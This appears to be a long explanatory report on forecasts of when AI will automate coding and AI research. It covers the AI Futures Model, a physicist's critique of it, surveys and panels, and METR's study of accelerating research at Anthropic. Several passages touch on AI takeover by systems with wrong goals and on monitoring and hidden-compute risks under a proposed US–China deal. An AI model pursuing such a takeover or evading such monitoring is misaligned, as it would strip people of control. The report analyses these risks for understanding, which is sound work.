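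Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the aim was for development to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". Hamamoto reports that Lifland's median estimate of the time between automated coding and AI that could take over from humans was about six years under Plan A and about one year in a race. Lifland put the chance of avoiding a takeover by AI with the wrong goals at 72% under Plan A and 25% in a race. He said he was "very much not confident" in the precise numbers but was confident that Plan A was substantially better. The six years are not directly comparable with the story's decade, because AI could become capable of a takeover well before it was superintelligent.

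### Does the plan need 2030?

Of the years in AI 2040, the one in the title could be changed most easily. In the story, humans hand some authority to AI systems in 2040, and soon afterward the systems begin an intelligence explosion, in which they rapidly improve themselves. Alexander wrote that this timing is "just for narrative flow". If the AI systems said that they needed until 2100 to be sure of their work, he thought people should give them that long. Yet 2040 is the year that people are likely to remember. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz predicted that most people would reduce the plan to a few points, including that superintelligence would still arrive by 2040.

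The 2030 date matters more because the deal has to come before full automation. In the story, governments reach the deal in 2029, about a year before companies would otherwise have automated AI research. Lifland's comparison of the plans also assumes that governments start attempting each one in early 2029. Kokotajlo co-wrote the plan, but his August 2026 median implied an even chance that full automation would come before 2029, which would make the plan's schedule too late.

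Alexander acknowledges the story's main optimistic assumption, that America makes only good choices while other countries behave as they naturally would. Less obviously, the date is also optimistic, because it gives American politicians an election campaign in which to argue about AI and a new presidential term in which to act. Even then, the authors describe the plan as arriving "only in the nick of time".

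Governments could start sooner, and the authors say they want something like Plan A soon because they don't know how much time remains. The first steps, such as declaring a country's chips and admitting inspectors, don't require much new technology. Alexander estimates that the equipment to monitor activity inside data centres would take one to two years to prepare, so work on it would have to begin well before a deal.

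Political support may be harder to bring forward. A commenter on AI Futures Project's launch post pointed out that the plan assumes a large change in how politicians think. By 2028, they would have to believe that a race to superintelligence is under way and that AI policy can't be separated from China policy. The commenter doubted that politicians see the two issues that way, and thought the story neglected a simpler response, a US government takeover of the AI companies. If AI research is automated in 2028 instead of 2030, politicians have two fewer years to change their minds.

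A deal signed after automation would also be weaker. The plan accounts for the possibility that one side hides some of its chips. Alexander put the hidden share at 1.5% and reported the team's estimate that a secret project of that size would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. That estimate presumably depends on how capable the project's AI is at the start. A country that already had AI that could do all its AI research could hide a copy along with the chips, and would probably need much less time.

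If automation comes much later than 2030, the plan has the opposite problem. Alexander gives three reasons why the deal can't last indefinitely. Arms control agreements tend to collapse, some within a few years. A hidden project becomes more dangerous the longer it runs. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, so eventually someone could train a dangerous system on a few scattered machines that no inspector would find.

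If the US and China signed an agreement in 2029, but companies would not otherwise have automated AI research until 2045, then for its first fifteen years the agreement would restrain systems that were not yet very dangerous. It might have collapsed by the time it was needed. Waiting until 2044 to sign would avoid that, but by then dangerous AI would be cheaper to train and harder to detect. Alexander accepts that if the 2040s bring only a few impressive inventions, he is "wrong about everything" and the plan doesn't matter much.

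So the plan depends on governments acting shortly before automation, whenever that is, and not on the year being 2030. A register of AI chips would be useful for almost any arrival date, and there is reason to begin it early because it takes about a year to compile in the story. Timing matters much more for a halt to all new training, because a halt is expensive from the first day and governments probably couldn't sustain it for long.

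One member of the team has invited others to write scenarios that vary Plan A's assumptions. A scenario in which companies are on course to automate AI research by the end of 2028 would be a good place to start. It would need a believable way for the current US administration to make the deal and to enforce it before the monitoring equipment was ready.

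## How are the probabilities for each year worked out, and how far do they differ?

In August 2026, Kokotajlo gave even odds that AI would fully automate coding by November 2027. Lifland's date for the same milestone was January 2030. Both used the same computer model, so the gap came from the numbers they fed into it and the corrections they made to its output.

Other forecasters rely on surveys, simpler calculations or judgement alone, and their medians range from 2027 to 2116. Some of that spread comes from disagreement about AI, but much of it comes from forecasting different events.

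### Drawing a line to automated coding

The AI Futures Model starts from a measure that rises as AI gets better at coding. The December 2025 version used METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that AI can complete with a given reliability. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* adds two alternatives, the leading AI company's revenue and coding uplift, which is how many times faster a company's software engineers work with AI. The model's team prefers coding uplift.

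The forecaster then has to estimate how fast the measure is growing and decide what level would indicate an Automated Coder (AC). That level is hard to set for time horizons. When the AI Futures Project published the December model, Kokotajlo wasn't sure whether AI would have to reliably do a month's work or a hundred years' work to qualify. The level is also hard to set for revenue, because nobody knows what a company with an AC would earn. Uplift is easier to interpret, since the definition of an AC compares what AI contributes with what the engineers do.

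The team also published a version of the uplift method that can be done by hand. It tracks the gain above 1, because an uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference. Kokotajlo's best guesses were that engineers already worked twice as fast (a gain of 1), that the gain doubled every five months, and that an AC would correspond to working 20 times as fast (a gain of 19). Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings (log₂ 19), or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028.

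The date of the AC depends more on the starting uplift than on the uplift an AC corresponds to. If an AC corresponds to 32 times instead of 20, as it does in the full model's median case, the date moves by less than four months. In one study, METR estimated the current uplift at between 1.04 and 1.2, but thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff gave an average estimate of 4 in an April 2026 survey. Starting from 1.2 delays the AC to May 2029, and starting from 4 brings it forward to September 2027.

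The five-month doubling time is partly a compromise. In Anthropic's surveys the uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the gain above 1 doubled about every two months. The team raised that to three and a half months because the company's newest model was ahead of its long-term trend. Kokotajlo then raised it to five, partly out of respect for Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, who both had the impression that progress was slower.

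### What the full model adds

The simple version keeps the doubling time fixed. In the full model, the doubling time depends on the leading company's computing power and human labour, and on how much AI is already helping.

The program moves forward in small steps. At each step, it calculates how much coding humans and AIs can do together, then combines that with the computing power available for experiments to get the rate of software progress. Software progress and larger training runs raise "effective compute", which is roughly the computing power needed to train an equally capable system using older software. More effective compute makes the AI more capable, so it does more of the coding at the next step.

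This feedback makes the predicted date earlier, but other parts of the model make it later. Companies can't keep buying chips and hiring researchers at the present rate. Each software improvement is harder to find than the last. Faster coding helps less once researchers are mostly waiting for experiments to finish.

After the AC arrives, the next thing to automate is research taste. All three forecasters assumed that a top researcher gets roughly four times as much out of each experiment as a typical researcher does. They guessed how quickly AI would move through that range, based partly on how quickly it had passed through the human range at other skills. Kokotajlo thought this was the best model of the process anyone had built, but he trusted it less for the period after automated coding than for the date of automated coding.

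The team fits a curve relating the leading company's revenue to its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one number. Revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15-point rise in the score, and the best score was rising by about 15 points a year. That would mean tenfold revenue growth every year, but the team expected a slowdown and assumed revenue would grow fivefold to sevenfold a year.

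Each forecaster weights time horizons, uplift and revenue, giving uplift the most weight, and the program mixes the results in those proportions. For Kokotajlo, all three gave nearly the same date for an AC, which he took as a reason to be somewhat more confident.

The three methods together give some reason for confidence in the results, but less than three separate forecasts would, because they share the same projections of computing power and staff, and the same person chose the settings. The team tried not to look at the results while choosing, but admitted that it might have leaned unconsciously towards its existing views.

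### Reading off the probabilities

The probabilities come from a Monte Carlo simulation of thousands of runs, each with randomly drawn settings. The simple uplift method allows a tiny version of this. Suppose today's uplift is 1.2, 2 or 4, and the gain doubles every 3.5, 5 or 8 months, with all nine combinations equally likely. The nine arrival dates run from May 2027 to around the end of 2030. Six are less than two years away, and the median is May 2028.

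In the real simulation, the curve on the chart shows how many runs finished in each period. If a forecaster gives 2029 a 12% chance, an AC arrived that year in 12% of the runs, not counting any changes the forecaster made afterwards.

### Correcting the model by hand

Those changes can be large. In December 2025 Lifland added more than a year to the model's median for AC, mainly to allow for mistakes he hadn't found. He had made a similar correction to the model behind *AI 2027*, and came to think that his later date looked more accurate than the model's. The new model had been tested much more, so he made a smaller allowance for error this time.

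Lifland also adjusted the results in the other direction. He raised the chance that superintelligence would follow within three years of an AC from 43% to 60%, because the model leaves out the possibility that AI will speed up chip design, chip production and the rest of the economy. Overall, he expected automated coding to arrive later than the model implied, with faster progress after that.

Kokotajlo had more trouble deciding which way to adjust the forecast. He felt strongly that automated coding was no more than five years away, and his intuition had served him well in the past. But he thought the model was probably right where it conflicted with his intuition, and that he should err towards caution. He also had private information that pointed to an earlier date, which readers couldn't check. He left the median unchanged and widened the forecast at both ends, giving a 9% chance of "things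 going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of no AGI even in 2050.

By August 2026 he was changing the model's date for AC by only one month. He moved it earlier because events seemed to be running at about 75% of the speed of *AI 2027*, a pace that would have put automated coding in mid-2027.

Halstead wrote some of his corrections into the simulation. In each run, he set the maximum time between AC and TED-AI at two, five or ten years, or set no maximum, with equal odds, to allow for AI that speeds up the production of its own hardware. He also gave each run a 25% chance of a six-month minimum for this period, in case research has bottlenecks that the model leaves out. The round numbers make it fairly clear that these are guesses, which is more honest than presenting them as measurements.

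### A physicist takes the model apart

In 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published the most thorough criticism of this kind of forecasting. It addressed the earlier model, published with *AI 2027*, and especially the assumption that time horizons might grow faster than exponentially.

Lifland and his co-author Nikola Jurkovic had each put about 40% of their probability on a curve in which every doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. Titotal pointed out that this curve reaches infinity on a fixed date. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second takes 4.05 and the third about 3.6. An endless series of doublings would take 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months, so AI would be able to do tasks of any length in less than four years, however weak it was at the start. One reader tested this by cutting the starting horizon in the simulation from 15 minutes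 to 15 nanoseconds, and the median date for a superhuman coder was still only 2035.

The curve also reduced the effect of a large disagreement between the forecasters. Lifland thought that a superhuman coder would need a time horizon of ten years, while Jurkovic thought a month and a half would be enough. The difference is a factor of 80, or more than six doublings. At a steady 4.5 months each, those doublings would take 28 months, but on the accelerating curve they take less than eight months.

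Titotal also found that the model fitted the past badly. When run backwards, the model's formula for AI's help with research implied that progress in 2025 was about 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate of how much AI had been helping was 3% to 30%.

METR had published only eleven data points, too few to distinguish between very different forecasts. Titotal fitted two curves to them, each with three adjustable numbers, and found almost no difference in how well they matched the data. The time horizon becomes infinite by 2030 on one curve and reaches a few months on the other.

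There were problems with the presentation too. A graph that the team had shared widely as its prediction had not come from the model. In the "benchmarks and gaps" version, the authors described fitting a curve to AI scores on a set of research tasks, but the simulation used dates that the forecasters had chosen themselves. (They said that the curve had informed their choice.)

Lifland and Kokotajlo thanked titotal, paid a $500 bounty, agreed that the graph was not representative and dropped one of their arguments for faster-than-exponential growth. But they did not accept that forecasters should leave something out because they have no data on it. They thought going from tasks that take 100 years to tasks that take 1,000 years is probably much easier than going from one day to ten, so acceleration was a serious possibility. Even without it, they put the chance of a superhuman coder by the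 end of 2027 above 10%. They called their model the "least bad" one available and challenged others to produce a better one.

The forecasters have a point about missing data, because leaving acceleration out of a model amounts to giving it a probability of zero, which would also be a guess. But this does little to justify the particular curve they used, and they conceded that the choice was fairly arbitrary. The data were not enough to choose between curves that gave dates years apart, so the results depended mostly on the forecasters' intuitions. Titotal did not offer another model and thought that people should look for plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty.

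### What the team changed

Lifland had already revised the model before the critique appeared. In the new version, the rate of acceleration varied between runs, and some runs started with ordinary exponential growth and sped up later. The medians for a superhuman coder rose to 2029 and 2030, with a roughly 25% to 40% chance of one by the end of 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that titotal's criticisms were not strong enough to move their overall median significantly. Lifland later added that changes made in response to the criticisms might move it significantly.

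The replacement model of December 2025 made a much bigger difference. With Lifland's settings at their medians, the date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from assuming that AI speeds up research less before it fully automates coding, a part of the old model that titotal had singled out. The team had overlooked an assumption that software improvements never get harder to find, and the program had a bug in how it estimated AI's help. Three other changes added about a year each: slower growth in computing power and staff, accounting for the computing power that experiments need, and revised estimates, mostly about time horizons.

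The shape of the curve still mattered a lot in the new model. When Kokotajlo replaced accelerating growth in time horizons with plain exponential growth and kept his other settings, his date for AC moved five years later, to 2034. When he also assumed the faster doubling of about four months seen in recent data, the date became 2030.

The move to coding uplift in August 2026 dealt with more of this problem. The team still expected uplift to accelerate somewhat, but its dates depended much less on how strongly. They now depended more on how much AI is helping engineers now, which is uncertain but can at least be measured.

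### How much of the width comes from the model?

In his December 2025 forecast, Lifland moved the model's 90% date from 2062 to 2085, which lengthened the wait from about 36 years to about 59. His judgement that the model might be wrong or incomplete therefore accounted for roughly 40% of the wait to his 90% date and about a quarter of the wait to his median.

The AI Futures Project acknowledged that only some of the model's settings come from data and that the others are intuitive guesses. The model provides a consistent way to get from those guesses to a date, which is useful because people are bad at working out in their heads what a five-month doubling time implies about 2030. But a wide range of outputs may only reflect a wide range of inputs.

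The late part of the distribution is especially weak. The team's rule of thumb is that a trend will probably last about as long again as it already has. METR's data went back to 2019, so by that rule it was reasonable to extend the trend into the early 2030s. The simulation runs into the 2050s and beyond, and the team accepts that it becomes more likely to diverge from reality the further it runs. A date like 2062 is better read as "much later, if things turn out to be hard" than as an estimate of the year.

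The August 2026 forecasts depended heavily on who was using the model. Kokotajlo, Halstead and Lifland used the same equations and milestone, and all assumed that development would go as fast as technically feasible. The dates by which they gave a 10% chance of reaching the milestone were within five months of each other: January, January and June 2027, respectively. Their 90% dates were April 2030, January 2050 and October 2070. Kokotajlo's 80% interval was a little over three years wide, while Lifland's was about 43 years wide.

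Kokotajlo and Lifland nearly agreed about how soon an AC might come, but they disagreed about what to expect if it didn't come soon. Kokotajlo thought there was only a 10% chance that an AC still wouldn't have arrived after April 2030, while Lifland put the chance at nearly half.

### Forecasts without a simulation

Some forecasters estimate the date more directly, by adding up how long each step should take. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt expected time horizons to double every 170 days. At that rate, it would take about four years for AI to reach an 80% success rate on month-long tasks. He guessed that fully automating research engineering would take around two more years, and the rest of AI research another three months to a year and a half. Counted from August 2025, these steps end between late 2031 and early 2033. Greenblatt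 put the chance of full automation at 15% by the start of 2029 and 45% by the start of 2033.

Greenblatt also identified two disagreements with Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo gave about a 35% chance that time horizons would start doubling twice as fast before AI could handle month-long tasks, while Greenblatt gave 10% or 15%. Greenblatt also expected a longer gap between AI doing month-long test tasks and AI replacing research engineers. Evidence on either question could bring their medians closer together.

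An older method estimates how much computing power it would take to train something like a human brain, and when researchers will have that much. Ajeya Cotra used it in 2020 and got a median of 2050 for AI as transformative as the Industrial Revolution. Tom Davidson later added the effect of AI on its own development, and his model gave 2040. Computing power and algorithms have since improved faster than he expected. According to the AI Futures Project, updating his model with the new data moves the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

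Toby Ord's forecast, from early 2026, is a direct judgement. His median for transformative AI was 2038, and his 80% interval ran from three to 100 years away. He loosely defined transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that was doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His main reason for such a wide interval was that well-informed people disagree. He argued that to be confident in a narrow range, you would have to think it very unlikely that some of your peers see things more clearly than you do.

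The AI Futures Project draws a different lesson from the same disagreement. It thinks most experts haven't thought very hard about when AGI will arrive, which is a reason for forecasters to work it out themselves. Ord's argument is strongest for people who can't judge between the models. Someone who has found a bug in one of them has a reason to give it less weight.

### Surveys, panels and crowds

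AI Impacts, a research group, has run the largest surveys of AI researchers, questioning thousands of people who had presented work at leading conferences. In its 2023 survey, the median date was 2047 for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than humans, and 2116 for all human occupations becoming fully automatable.

An occupation is a collection of tasks, so it is hard to see why machines that could do every task would need another 69 years before they could do every job. The answers also changed a lot depending on whether AI Impacts asked for the probability of arrival by a given year or the year by which arrival would reach a given probability. The survey still has some value, but these inconsistencies suggest that many of the researchers had no settled view. Their views were also changing quickly. Ord calculated that the expected wait for machines that could do every task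 had fallen by about 30% in the year since the previous survey.

Panels can improve on this by choosing people more carefully and asking them repeatedly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reported median dates for AGI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have unusually good records at prediction. It defined AGI as AI that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. A company could automate all its AI research well before any AI met this demanding standard in law or psychotherapy.

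The 2050 date is also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The panel's median estimate of that chance was 80%, where AGI counts as having arrived if most of the panel agrees that it exists. Someone who held both median views would give AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2050, so their overall median would be later than 2050.

Crowd forecasts tend to be earlier. In July 2026, the forecast on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, was August 2028 for the first "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system. The crowds were similar, but their dates were four years apart because the questions set different tests. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project cited a combined forecast from Metaculus and Manifold, a prediction market, that gave AGI a 50% chance by 2030. An advantage of these sites is that people can change their forecasts whenever something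 happens. However, anyone can take part, and it's unclear how much thought each person has given to the question.

### The forecasts side by side

Two of the forecasts in the table are from November 2026, after METR reported on the pace of research at Anthropic. One is the AI Futures Project's forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), and the other is from Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*. He also wrote that if nobody slowed AI down, he would be surprised, but not shocked, to see nothing close to a SAR by the end of 2028.

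| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Condition | Median | 80% interval, where known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | August 2026 | AC | As fast as technically feasible | November 2027 | January 2027 to April 2030 |
| Halstead | August 2026 | AC | As fast as technically feasible | January 2029 | January 2027 to January 2050 |
| Lifland | August 2026 | AC | As fast as technically feasible | January 2030 | June 2027 to October 2070 |
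| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | SAR | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Likely in 2027 | – |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | November 2026 | SAR | None stated | After 2027, but not by much | – |
| Greenblatt | August 2025 | Full automation of AI research | None stated | After the start of 2033 (45% by then) | 15% by the start of 2029 |
| Ord | Early 2026 | Transformative AI | None stated | 2038 | 3 to 100 years away |
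| Metaculus users | July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | None stated | August 2028 | – |
| Metaculus users | July 2026 | First general AI system | None stated | October 2032 | – |
| Superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AGI, on the panel's demanding definition | AGI arrives before 2100 | 2047 | – |
| Expert panel | April–May 2026 | AGI, on the panel's demanding definition | AGI arrives before 2100 | 2050 | – |
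| AI researchers | 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | Science continues without major disruption | 2047 | A few years to centuries |
| AI researchers | 2023 | All occupations fully automatable | Science continues without major disruption | 2116 | – |

The spread of almost ninety years in the medians overstates how much experts disagree, because the rows differ in milestone, condition and date. Where these match, the medians are much closer, about two years apart for the three AC forecasts and three years apart for the Forecasting Research Institute's experts and superforecasters. Kokotajlo's date for AC is 22 years before the expert panel's date for AGI, but he could accept that AI abilities will spread slowly into other professions without changing his date. Some of the gap must still be real disagreement, because he expects AI to match top experts at virtually all cognitive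 tasks soon after it automates coding.

A forecast's date and assumptions also matter. Greenblatt's row is from August 2025, and the researchers answered AI Impacts' survey before coding agents were much use. A forecast that assumes nobody slows AI down should be earlier than one that allows for new laws, accidents or a treaty. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project hadn't been clear about which kind it was making. Its supplementary materials implied that it allowed for slowdowns, but some of the team assumed there wouldn't be any.

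### Dates from the companies

AI companies have published dates without probability distributions, so their dates don't belong in the table. OpenAI's date, March 2028, is a goal. The Indian Express quotes the company as "making strong progress" towards a model that can "further progress on deep learning and alignment" by then. A system could do that while people still ran the research, so OpenAI might meet the goal well before full automation.

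Anthropic's March 2025 statement that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027 is closer to a forecast, but it is unclear how confident the company was. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called 2026 or 2027 "most likely" in January 2025. A month later he wrote that such AI was possible by 2026 or 2027 and almost certain by 2030. In his analysis for Redwood Research, from about November 2025, Greenblatt settled on a probability of about 50%. He noted that "we expect" sounds like more than 50%, while phrases such as "pretty well on track" could mean something more like 25%.

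To see what that forecast would require, Greenblatt compressed the events of *AI 2027* into 60% of the time. AI would have to make research engineers almost three times as productive by June 2026 and about five times as productive by September. It would automate their work entirely by December, and all of AI research by February 2027. METR's trend pointed to much less capable AI at the end of 2026, able to complete 16-hour test tasks about half the time. Greenblatt put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%. He made that estimate a year before METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which led several forecasters to move their dates earlier.

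Greenblatt gives powerful AI a 6% chance of arriving by early 2027, and he reads Anthropic's forecast as giving it 50%. If it doesn't arrive by then, the evidence would favour his forecast by a little less than two to one (94% to 50%). If it does, the evidence would favour Anthropic's by about eight to one (50% to 6%).

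## What did the evidence of 2025 and 2026 do to the forecasts?

In January 2025, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027. A year later, it was December 2030. Ten months after that, he expected a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027. Lifland's forecast started later but followed much the same pattern, moving further out and then back.

Some of this movement came from fixes to a forecasting model or from a company disclosing things it already partly knew, rather than from news about AI. A small part would have happened even if nobody had learned anything.

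### Later through 2025

The AI Futures Project has published reasons for most of the changes in both men's AGI medians. Kokotajlo moved his median from 2028 to the end of 2029 in August 2025, around the time of a conversation with Greenblatt, whose view he broadly shared. By November he was saying "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though", because events were running somewhat behind *AI 2027*. In January 2026 his median was December 2030.

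Lifland moved his forecast from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025. He had corrected his team's model and taken account of what he called "downlift", after an experiment by METR found that experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools than without them. In November he moved his forecast to 2035 because of early results from the AI Futures Model, which the team had not yet released.

Of Lifland's three reasons, only the downlift was a new observation about AI. The other two were changes to his method.

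In 2025, both forecasters' published dates got later for the first time. Lifland's median was 2060 in 2021. He moved it to 2050 in 2022, after he and other forecasters badly underestimated AI's progress on two tests of mathematics and general knowledge, and he kept moving it earlier for almost three more years.

### How a median moves when nothing happens

If a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance of happening by a certain day and the day passes without it, only the other 80% of the probability remains. Half of that lies before the forecaster's old 60th percentile, which becomes the new median. In general, if the chance of arrival by now was *p* percent, the event's absence alone moves the median to the old (50 + *p*/2)th percentile. In December 2025, Lifland gave automated coding a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027, so reaching mid-2027 without it would move his median to the old 55th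 percentile.

The number of months that adds depends on how spread out the later dates are. The lognormal forecast with a median of 4 years and a spread of 1 gives about an 8% chance of arrival in the first year. If that year passes without arrival and nobody learns anything else, the median date moves about five months later, leaving it 3.4 years away instead of 3.

This drift is consistent with unbiased forecasting. In the 8% of cases where the event arrives in the first year, the forecaster's median turns out to have been much too late, but no updated forecasts follow because the event has already happened. People who follow a sensible forecaster will therefore tend to see the date slip until the event happens. To keep the same date through several uneventful years, a forecaster would need steady evidence that AI was ahead of schedule.

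Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's AGI median slipped by roughly two and a half years (counting "2028" as the middle of that year). The passage of nine months would explain only a few months of that. The rest had to come from what he learned about AI, or from how he and his team modelled it.

### Coding agents change the direction

In April 2026 the AI Futures Project announced that it had moved its forecasts earlier. Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder (AC) went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for TED-AI, the milestone they treat as AGI, moved about a year and a half earlier.

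The main reason was that AI's time horizon on coding tasks was growing faster than they had thought. METR had released a new version of its measurements, and three new models had continued the fast trend of the previous two years. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from five and a half months to four, and Lifland cut his to four and a half. Kokotajlo had also thought an AC would need to complete tasks that take a person three years, with 80% reliability, but after seeing what Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could do, he thought one year would be enough.

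Suppose AI needed eight more doublings to reach the three-year bar, a number chosen only for illustration. At five and a half months each, they would take 44 months. Lowering the bar to one year removes about 1.6 doublings, since log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6, and the remaining 6.4 would take about 26 months at the faster rate. Together, the two changes would bring the AC forward by roughly 18 months, which is about how far Kokotajlo moved his forecast.

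The team also looked at evidence from outside the tests. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was bringing in more than $2.5 billion a year by early February, nine months after its release. Researchers whom the team respected at AI companies still expected to automate their own work sooner than the team did, and they had become more insistent. The team gave their view a little weight. If nobody at the companies had expected an AC by 2029, the team would have had good reason to doubt one, so the fact that some did was some evidence for it.

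The August forecasts, which relied more on how much AI speeds up engineers, brought the AC dates forward again.

| Date | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 | The models behind *AI 2027* |
| July–August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 | 2033 | Model corrections and "downlift" (Lifland) |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 | Events slower than *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo), a new model (Lifland) |
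| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 | – |
| January 2026 | AC | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | AC | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons, better coding agents |
| August 2026 | AC | November 2027 | January 2030 | More weight on coding uplift |
| August 2026 | SAR | End of 2028 | About 2030 | – |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 | METR's study of Anthropic |

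Kokotajlo's date for automated coding moved by about two years between January and August, which is a large change for a forecast in seven months. The gap between his December 2030 and November 2027 dates is three years, but the first date is for AGI and the second is for automated coding.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR's staff examined internal data at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and included about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free.

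The central measurement was METR's comparison of how fast Anthropic's models' scores rose before and after October 2025 on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scores rose 1.9 times as fast after that date (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), which is about two years of earlier progress in one year. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the result in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, on thezvi.

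The Indian Express reported that three of Anthropic's unreleased models had finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz thinks that someone who saw only the public models could argue for a single jump, at a model called Mythos, with no lasting change in speed. The unreleased models make that argument much harder to defend. Adding the newest of them also raised the estimate above the 1.7 that Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model.

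The confidence interval leaves out much of the uncertainty because, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, it covers only the error in each model's score. When METR varied its assumption about how the difficulty of the test tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. METR therefore drew a looser overall conclusion. Most of the team, though not all, thought that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

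METR then looked for the cause, and was confident that Anthropic had not simply begun to increase its training compute faster. Causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but by October 2026 METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. One Anthropic researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

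In informal Slack polls, staff also said that the best internal model made them, on average, about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and because a faster employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

Outsiders can check very little of this. METR wrote that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, with the stated aim of not helping other developers go faster. METR could say where a redaction mattered but not what had been removed. It acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret it as a whole.

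### Old news inside the company

Anthropic has set a warning threshold for itself, which 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes as the point at which AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but estimated it at less than twofold.

A confidential version was less reassuring. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's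 early warning threshold. A few days before METR published the review, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatic acceleration, as Dean Ball noted in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*.

In August, Anthropic privately thought that AI might be nearly doubling the speed of its research. That same month, the AI Futures Project published forecasts in which even Kokotajlo gave less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. So some of the shock in November came from learning what people inside one company had already suspected in August, rather than from any change in the world since then.

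Mowshowitz, writing on thezvi, asked impatiently whether people had really needed METR's staff to confirm what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about their own pace. He thought they should have moved their dates months earlier. That criticism is easier to make once the companies have turned out to be right. Anthropic had also predicted "powerful AI" for late 2026 or early 2027, so a forecaster in August had good reason to want an independent check of the data.

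### From "twice as fast" to February 2027

The AI Futures Project published its response on 10 November. Lifland and colleagues first estimated the pace due to AI alone, because that is what their model produces, and put it at 1.7 times the old pace. A rough calculation gives the same number. The measured pace was 1.9 times the old one, and 80% of that 0.9 increase is about 0.7.

They stressed that a 1.7-fold increase in the overall pace of research is a much bigger change than employees being 1.7 times as productive. Research also depends on computing power for experiments, which AI assistance doesn't increase, so a company needs a far larger gain in its researchers' output to raise the overall pace by that much. Anthropic's staff reported 12-fold gains, but the company was moving only about twice as fast.

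Their model had treated such a speed-up as very unlikely, so they filtered its output, keeping only the simulation runs in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. The nine-run version of the uplift method, which gave a median of May 2028 for automated coding, shows how filtering works. If solid evidence showed that engineers already worked 4 times as fast with AI, rather than 1.2 or 2 times, only three runs would remain. Their dates are May 2027, September 2027 and May 2028, so the median would become September 2027, eight months earlier, without any change to the equations.

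In the real model, the surviving runs had a median SAR date of February 2027. The dates became later when the team also required runs to have a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, because a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 over six months is slower than the growth in most of the surviving runs.

The team also made several simpler estimates.

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Model runs that match a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |
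| Research taste keeps improving at the recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Research uplift gained per point on the capabilities index keeps growing | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's graph of how much of its research is automated, extended | Late 2027 |
| A toy model by Tom Davidson, if software progress alone can run away | Some time in 2027 |
| Staff's self-reported uplift keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |

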